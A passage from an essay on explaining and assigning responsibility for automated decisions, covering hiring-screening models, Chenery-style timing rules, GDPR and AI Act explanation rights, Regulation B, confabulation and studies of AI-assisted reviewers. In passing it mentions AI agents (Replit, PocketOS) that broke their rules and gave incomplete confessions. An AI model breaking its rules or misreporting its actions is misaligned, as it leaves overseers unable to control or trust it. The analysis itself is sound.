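A fluent explanation from a screening model might help the company in an intentional-discrimination case, where the employer need only offer a legitimate reason supported by some evidence. This is an inference from the older cases, and a judge might well want evidence for the reason beyond the model's own account. In a disparate-impact case, the explanation would be almost useless because the company would have to defend the screening practice itself, and rejection letters citing references would not show that the model selects better payroll staff. Amina would find a disparate-impact claim easier to bring over the model's decisions than over Ruth's, since one rejection by Ruth is far too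 little to reveal a pattern.

### Reasons that come too late

Courts reviewing a US government agency's decision place great weight on when the agency gave its reasons. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a company's managers, who had bought shares during its reorganisation, exchange them on the same terms as other shareholders. The Commission relied on what it took to be settled principles from earlier court decisions, but the Supreme Court found that those decisions didn't support the refusal. The Commission's lawyers offered other grounds, but the Court held that it could uphold the refusal only on the grounds the Commission itself had given.

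The Commission reconsidered the case, reached the same result for new reasons, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947. An agency may therefore change its reasons, but it has to make a new decision based on them.

The Court applied the rule again in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2017, the department had ended DACA, a programme that gave people brought to the United States as children protection from deportation. The department's short memo relied on the attorney general's view that the programme was unlawful. After a court found this explanation inadequate, a new secretary issued a second memo that added policy reasons. The Supreme Court refused to consider the added reasons because she had chosen to explain the old decision rather than make a new one. It then held that the original explanation was inadequate.

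Justice Kavanaugh disagreed about the second memo, arguing that the rule was meant to stop lawyers from inventing justifications in court, not to stop the responsible official from explaining a policy more fully. The majority answered that requiring a new decision keeps agencies accountable and lets the public respond to the real grounds. Evidence about self-explanation gives the majority some further support, because an official who has spent a year defending a policy may sincerely remember having had reasons that she only thought of later.

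But a reason given at the time of a decision can still be confabulated. Ruth could have written "better references" on the day she hired Daniel and been wrong about why she chose him. *Chenery* would exclude a reason she added six months later, even if it was the true one and she had only just recognised it. Courts using the rule check the reason's date and source and whether it supports the decision, but these checks don't establish what caused the decision.

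Courts look behind the stated reason only in unusual cases. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the commerce secretary said he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. Records showed that he had wanted the question long before, and that his staff had solicited the Justice Department's request. The Supreme Court called the explanation contrived and sent the decision back. Emails and memos settled the point because the officials had written down what they were doing. An official who is unaware of her own motive may leave no such record.

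The rule binds federal agencies, not private companies. If an agency used a model to refuse a permit and asked it for reasons only after the applicant sued, those reasons would almost certainly come too late. If the model wrote its reasons beforehand and an official adopted them, the reasons would meet the timing requirement. *Chenery* would not require the agency to show that the written reasons had influenced the model's recommendation, though a court could still find them inadequate. This is again an inference, since none of these cases involved a model.

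### Duties to explain automated decisions

Rules for automated decisions come closer to requiring a faithful explanation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

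A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet later gave the customer information that pointed to good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

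The words "actually applied" matter most here. The judgment doesn't discuss confabulation or language models, but an explanation that names references when the model relied on a career gap does not describe the principles actually applied, however clear the explanation or sincere the company. The Court also suggested that telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result might be enough. A counterfactual test provides that kind of information.

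A company could resist by arguing that the details are trade secrets, but the Court held that it must then give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which will weigh both sides' interests. It could also argue that a person made the final decision. However, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The company would therefore have a weak defence if a manager merely clicked "confirm", but this right might not apply if the manager reassessed Amina's application.

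Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, doubt that such rights can work. They argue that legal duties to give reasons were designed for people, who decide more carefully when they know they will have to justify themselves. Such a duty doesn't make a model more careful. They fear that its explanations will make people trust the system without helping them to contest its decisions. The 2025 judgment partly answers this concern, because an explanation that matches the real procedure gives people something to contest. But Amina can't see whether it matches, so the right depends heavily on regulators and courts being willing to check.

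Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that a person makes with a model's help. Someone significantly affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

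Amina may not be able to use Article 86 yet. The main rules on high-risk hiring systems, like the logging duties, won't apply until December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its starting date may already have passed. But a company could reply that its system doesn't count as high-risk until the main rules apply, and that argument seems fairly strong.

The wording of Article 86 is also weaker than the Court's, because it doesn't expressly require the deployer to explain what was "actually applied". A company might claim that a readable letter listing experience and references covers the main elements of the decision. A court would probably reject a letter it knew to be false, since a false explanation is hardly meaningful. It is less certain how a court would treat a true but incomplete explanation, like Ruth's remark that Daniel already knew the software.

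American credit law is more explicit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. If the age of a car counted against an applicant, the lender has to say so, even if she can't see how it relates to her ability to repay.

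This is close to the researchers' definition of a faithful explanation, though limited to the main factors. The commentary also describes acceptable ways to find them. With a traditional scoring system, a lender can identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who barely qualified. A language model that reads a whole application gives no separate score for each factor, so a lender using one would need another method, such as counterfactual tests. The duty has no exception for lenders whose models are hard to explain.

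A fluent explanation would therefore fail if it named the wrong factors. Regulation B excuses innocent mistakes in these notices only if they are mechanical, electronic or clerical errors that happened despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent them. It is an open question whether a model's false explanation could count as an electronic error. A lender that had copied the explanations into its letters without testing them would struggle to show that it had such procedures.

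## Assigning responsibility among people, companies and AI systems

A lender can break the law by sending an applicant a false explanation that everyone involved believed. Deciding who is responsible involves three separate questions: who made or caused the decision, who must answer for it, and who deserves blame or should pay. If a clerk trips and drops Amina's application into a shredder, the clerk caused the loss. The office manager may have to explain why nobody kept a copy, and the company may have to pay for Amina to attend a second interview, though nobody deserves much blame.

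The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains that Gary Watson separates attributability from accountability. A decision is attributable to a person if it reflects her values. Holding her accountable means demanding that she meet certain standards and responding adversely if she doesn't, which raises questions of fairness. David Shoemaker adds a third category, answerability. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Responsibility from the Margins*, he holds that attributability concerns a person's character, answerability her judgement, and accountability her regard for others.

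When Ruth rejects Amina because of her name, we can ask whether the rejection reveals a prejudice, whether Ruth should have to justify it, and whether she showed Amina so little regard that Ruth deserves resentment or a penalty. The clerk's accident raises none of these questions, because tripping reveals nothing about his values.

Philosophers disagree about whether Ruth must answer for a reaction she doesn't know she had. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Angela Smith (2012) takes Shoemaker to mean that we can sensibly demand a justification only if the person is aware of the judgement behind her attitude and endorses it. Smith disagrees, using the example of someone who sincerely believes in equality but still treats job applicants' race as a reason not to hire them. Smith argues that such a person must answer for this, because her stated beliefs don't settle what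 she treats as a reason.

Smith doesn't hold people responsible for genuine phobias. If the name affected Ruth more like a phobia than a judgement, Smith's argument may not cover her reaction. The argument could still cover her failure to take care, because Smith thinks people must answer for many things they unintentionally fail to do.

### Blame for a sincere mistake

Ruth could be to blame for rejecting Amina, for giving a false reason, or for not guarding against a known weakness.

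Whether she is to blame for the rejection depends on what blame requires. Some philosophers think she is to blame if the decision reflects her judgements, even if nobody could expect her to see that it was wrong. Others think it is unfair to blame people for what they couldn't recognise or control. Amina has a legitimate complaint on either view.

Giving the false reason is a lesser fault, because Ruth didn't lie. At most, she claimed to know more about her motives than she did. Her employer may share the blame. *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* argues that people confabulate because they want to meet an obligation to explain their attitudes knowledgeably. If so, a company that treats "I don't know" as a sign of incompetence will probably hear more false reasons.

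The case for blaming Ruth is clearest if she ignored a precaution. People can be responsible for the consequences of their conduct if they foresaw them, or could and should have foreseen them. Suppose a training course taught Ruth that names sway recruiters, and her software had a button to hide names, but she never pressed it because she thought she was fair. She would then be partly responsible for the result, even though she never noticed the name's effect. If she had neither the training nor the button, the company would bear most of the responsibility.

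Bortolotti and her colleague Ema Sullivan-Bissett argue that confabulation can also have benefits. They call a faulty belief "epistemically innocent" if it helps someone gain or use knowledge and nothing better could have done so at the time. In *Confabulation*, Bortolotti imagines that an unconscious bias leads Ruth to recommend Tim over Arya for a research job, and that Ruth wrongly says he is more confident and experienced. Her explanation makes the bias harder to detect, but it also gives the rest of the panel claims to challenge.

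Believing that they decide for good reasons may also help people persist with their goals. Bortolotti cites research in which graduates looking for work were more likely to get desirable offers if they played down the inconsistency of their preferences, though this doesn't prove that doing so helped them get the offers.

Elly Vintiadis objects that a victim of domestic violence may make excuses for her attacker, and that in a society where such violence is common, people might not challenge those excuses. Bortolotti replies that confabulation is only potentially innocent, and that whether it is innocent depends partly on the social context.

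Bortolotti considers a confabulation less harmful if the facts it cites are true, because it then doesn't commit the speaker to further false beliefs. But if Tim had more experience, Arya would be worse off than if the claim were false, because checking it wouldn't expose the bias.

These benefits don't remove the duty to take precautions. They go mostly to the person who confabulates, while the rejected applicant bears much of the harm. Ruth could hide applicants' names and still feel competent and discuss her reasons with colleagues. Her false reason might even help her improve. Murphy‐Hollies (2024), in *The Know‐How of Virtue*, argues that people who poorly understand their reasons can still develop virtue, which fits Peters's idea that stated reasons regulate later decisions. Ruth might then deserve more blame for ignoring references next time than for wrongly citing them as her reason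 this time.

### Blaming a system that explains itself

A screening model can't necessarily answer for rejecting Amina, even if it caused the rejection and writes a reply when she asks why. *Moral and Criminal Responsibility* argues that before holding someone answerable, we must consider their capacities both when they acted and when we ask them about it. By the time Amina asks, the model may have no record of the decision, and it can't compensate her even if it does.

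*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations may lead people to blame a system and obscure its developer's responsibility. People judge one another partly by their reasons, so a system that gives reasons can seem to have acted on them. Its behaviour may then look intentional, which tends to increase blame. Explanations can also make a system seem more capable, and people assign more blame to those they think could have prevented a harm.

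Explanations may also shift blame to the person affected. If an applicant learns from a model's explanation that she would have been accepted with one more certificate, others may conclude that the result was in her control, even though it often isn't. Lima and colleagues give the example of telling people they didn't get a loan because they lacked collateral, which gives them nothing useful to act on. Developers could use both effects to distance themselves from a decision, a practice known as "agency laundering".

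The evidence for this argument is mostly indirect. Lima and colleagues cite studies in which people blamed AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. These studies show that people are willing to blame machines, but not that explanations make them more willing. Lima and colleagues infer that effect largely from research on how people blame one another. In a direct test, participants would read about the same wrongful rejection with or without an explanation, then rate separately how much they blame the model, the developer and the employer. Separate ratings are needed because people might blame the model more without blaming the developer any less.

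Courts could also hold developers liable regardless of whom the public blames. Lima and colleagues accept this, but warn that laws at odds with public opinion could slow the adoption of useful systems. Another reply is that an accurate explanation can direct attention to the developer. If a company tells Amina that the model gives lower scores to names like hers, she is likely to ask who trained and tested it. The greater danger comes from explanations that mention only the model, such as the Replit agent's confession, which left out the shared database.

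### Apologies and confessions from models

Michael McKenna describes moral responsibility as an exchange. One person acts, another responds, for example with blame, and the first then gives an account of what they did, which may include an apology. The PocketOS agent's confession that it had broken its rules had the form of such an account.

A model's apology can be useful as a plain acknowledgment that a customer's complaint is justified, and a confession may include a rule or command for investigators to check. But remorseful wording is poor evidence of remorse, and a model's promises to do better and its stated reasons usually won't carry over to the next conversation.

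Amina needs an apology from the company, because only the company can reconsider her application, compensate her and stop using the model until someone has fixed it. The company shouldn't treat the matter as closed even if the model has already apologised.

### Do explanations help human reviewers?

Companies often have a person approve a model's recommendations. Lima and colleagues note that if something goes wrong, the people using a system may absorb some of the developer's responsibility because they are closest to the harmful decision. It is fair to blame a reviewer for missing an error only if they had a realistic chance of catching it, and explanations are supposed to help reviewers catch errors.

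Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, with 228 evaluators who screened 48 entries to a health innovation competition. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, 72 of the evaluators were experts, and GPT-4 supplied the recommendations. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw only a recommendation to pass or fail an entry, and others also saw a written rationale.

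The rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the recommendations, but their decisions were no better than with recommendations alone. The 2025 version of the study reports that both groups with AI help did better than people working alone. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that a later version found an improvement only for recommendations without rationales. In that later version, the rationales made evaluators less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong and led them to reject more entries that an independent expert panel wanted to advance. The panel is an imperfect standard, since experts can also misjudge an unusual idea.

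*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 320 people recruited online. Participants predicted whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

The explanations did not significantly affect accuracy. People who saw neutral explanations followed the model more often than those who saw only its prediction. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance came when the model was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations didn't increase reliance further, but they slowed people down.

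Expert reviewers may get more from explanations. Digital Health Insights describes an experiment in which explanations didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnoses but made their confidence better match their accuracy. A physician who knows when to doubt a diagnosis can order another test, whereas a manager with 18 seconds for each application doesn't have time to investigate further.

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as AI becomes more reliable, organisations will find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it. A reviewer who has approved 500 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

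Reviewers may also invent their own reasons for a recommendation they simply accepted. Suppose a manager sees the model's recommendation to reject Amina, glances at her application and agrees. When someone asks why, he says her references seemed thin. He may believe he reached this assessment himself, just as Wu's annotators often justified answers they had rejected. The file would then contain two matching explanations that look independent, although the manager would have accepted Amina without the recommendation.

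Researchers could measure how often people fail to report a recommendation's influence on their decisions. Suppose they give 200 managers the same job application and randomly show half of them a recommendation to reject it. If 30 of the 100 managers without the recommendation reject the applicant, and 50 of the 100 with it do, the recommendation accounts for about 20 rejections. If only two managers mention it when explaining their decisions, most of its influence has gone unreported.

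### Recording a judgement before seeing the model's

One remedy is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the model's recommendation. The manager reads Amina's application, then records a decision and the main reason for it. The software locks this entry before displaying the recommendation. He can still change his mind, but the record will show that he did so after seeing the recommendation.

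When a manager locks in a decision before seeing the model's recommendation, the recommendation can't have influenced it, so any disagreement between the two is informative. If the manager then changes 40 decisions in a month, all towards the model's recommendation, the company should check whether those changes were improvements.

Some experimental evidence supports this remedy. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways to make people think before relying on AI advice, including having them decide before seeing it. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with just showing explanations, but people liked the most effective designs least. This combined result doesn't show how much deciding first contributed.

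A related approach is to give reviewers evidence without a recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposed that reviewers choose which possibilities to explore and the system supply evidence for and against each. Results have been mixed. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) cites an earlier experiment in which this approach improved decisions without taking longer. But its own experiment found no significant improvement, and participants made little use of the evidence. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), participants used the evidence more often under this approach, but in some cases many simply followed it to a wrong answer.

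Neither experiment tested locking the reviewer's first judgement, and doing so wouldn't remove the reviewer's own biases. If Ruth were the reviewer, Amina's name could sway her before she saw the model's view, so the company should hide names at this stage.

Reading every application also takes up much of the time the model was supposed to save. The company could instead require reviewers to make a first judgement on only a random sample, including applications the model would accept. For the rest, it could withhold the model's rationales from reviewers, as *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) suggests. It could still keep the rationales in the audit trail, and it would still owe Amina an accurate explanation.

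### Dividing responsibility for one rejection

Suppose a developer's tests show that its screening model gives lower scores to applicants with names like Amina's. The developer warns customers in its technical documentation and provides a setting that hides names. Amina's prospective employer, the deployer, leaves the setting off. It gives a manager one hour to confirm 200 rejections, and his screen shows scores and explanations but not the applications. The model's explanation for Amina's score is that her references are weak, and the manager confirms her rejection.

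| Party | Control | Knowledge of the risk | Ability to prevent or insure the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trained the model and chose its default settings | Had the test results | Could fix the model for every customer and buy insurance |
| Deployer | Chose the model, its settings and the manager's workload | Had the warning | Could hide names cheaply and buy insurance |
| Reviewer | Could stop this rejection | Knew nothing about the name problem | Could complain about the workload, but could not realistically cover the loss |

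The manager had the last chance to stop the rejection, but he seems less responsible than that suggests. He had 18 seconds and no application to read, so his control was mostly nominal. He should answer for confirming decisions he couldn't assess, and perhaps for not complaining. The employer should answer for giving him that task.

The developer and the employer both knew about the risk, which is a reason to hold them responsible. The developer sold the model with names visible by default, but it warned its customers, and the employer could easily have acted on the warning. It therefore seems fair for the employer to compensate Amina first, and to recover part of the money from the developer if the unsafe default contributed to her loss. If the developer had hidden its test results, it should pay most of the compensation. The manager would deserve more blame if he had ignored an obvious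 error despite having half an hour and the full application.

Lima and colleagues place more responsibility on developers. They argue that developers often have the most money to compensate people, profit from their systems, and may keep building unsafe systems if they never have to pay compensation. They don't claim that developers should always bear sole responsibility. In hiring, the employer may also be large and profitable, and it decides how to use the model, so the same arguments often apply to it.

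### Paying without fault

Responsibility is harder to assign if nobody knew about the problem and reasonable tests had missed it. A rule based on fault would leave Amina to bear the loss. Under liability without fault, the employer or developer would pay even if it had been careful. Amina would still have to show that she lost the job because of her name, but she wouldn't have to prove that anyone had been careless or dishonest.

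One objection to making companies compensate people for a model's errors is that it could discourage them from using valuable systems. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 20 of every 100,000 applicants, and each of the 20 loses £10,000. Compensating them would cost the employer £200,000, or £2 per application. If the model saves the employer only £1 of staff time per application, the employer will stop using it.

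That may be the right result, because the model causes more loss than it saves. But the comparison leaves out the mistakes people make. If Ruth's errors cost applicants £3 per application and the company doesn't have to pay for them, it will keep using Ruth even though the model does less harm. The company should therefore pay for wrongful rejections whether Ruth or the model made them. Errors would then cost it £2 per application with the model instead of £3 with Ruth, and with the £1 saved in staff time, it would be £2 per application better off using the model.

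Insurance can spread the cost of rare, large claims, and insurers could charge less to companies that hide names and test their models. Insurance works less well if most of a system's benefits go to people who don't pay for its mistakes. For example, a hospital might have to compensate patients harmed by a diagnostic model but receive little of the value of the lives the model saved. In such cases, a public fund could cover part of the compensation, while the hospital and developer remained fully liable for harm caused by their own carelessness.
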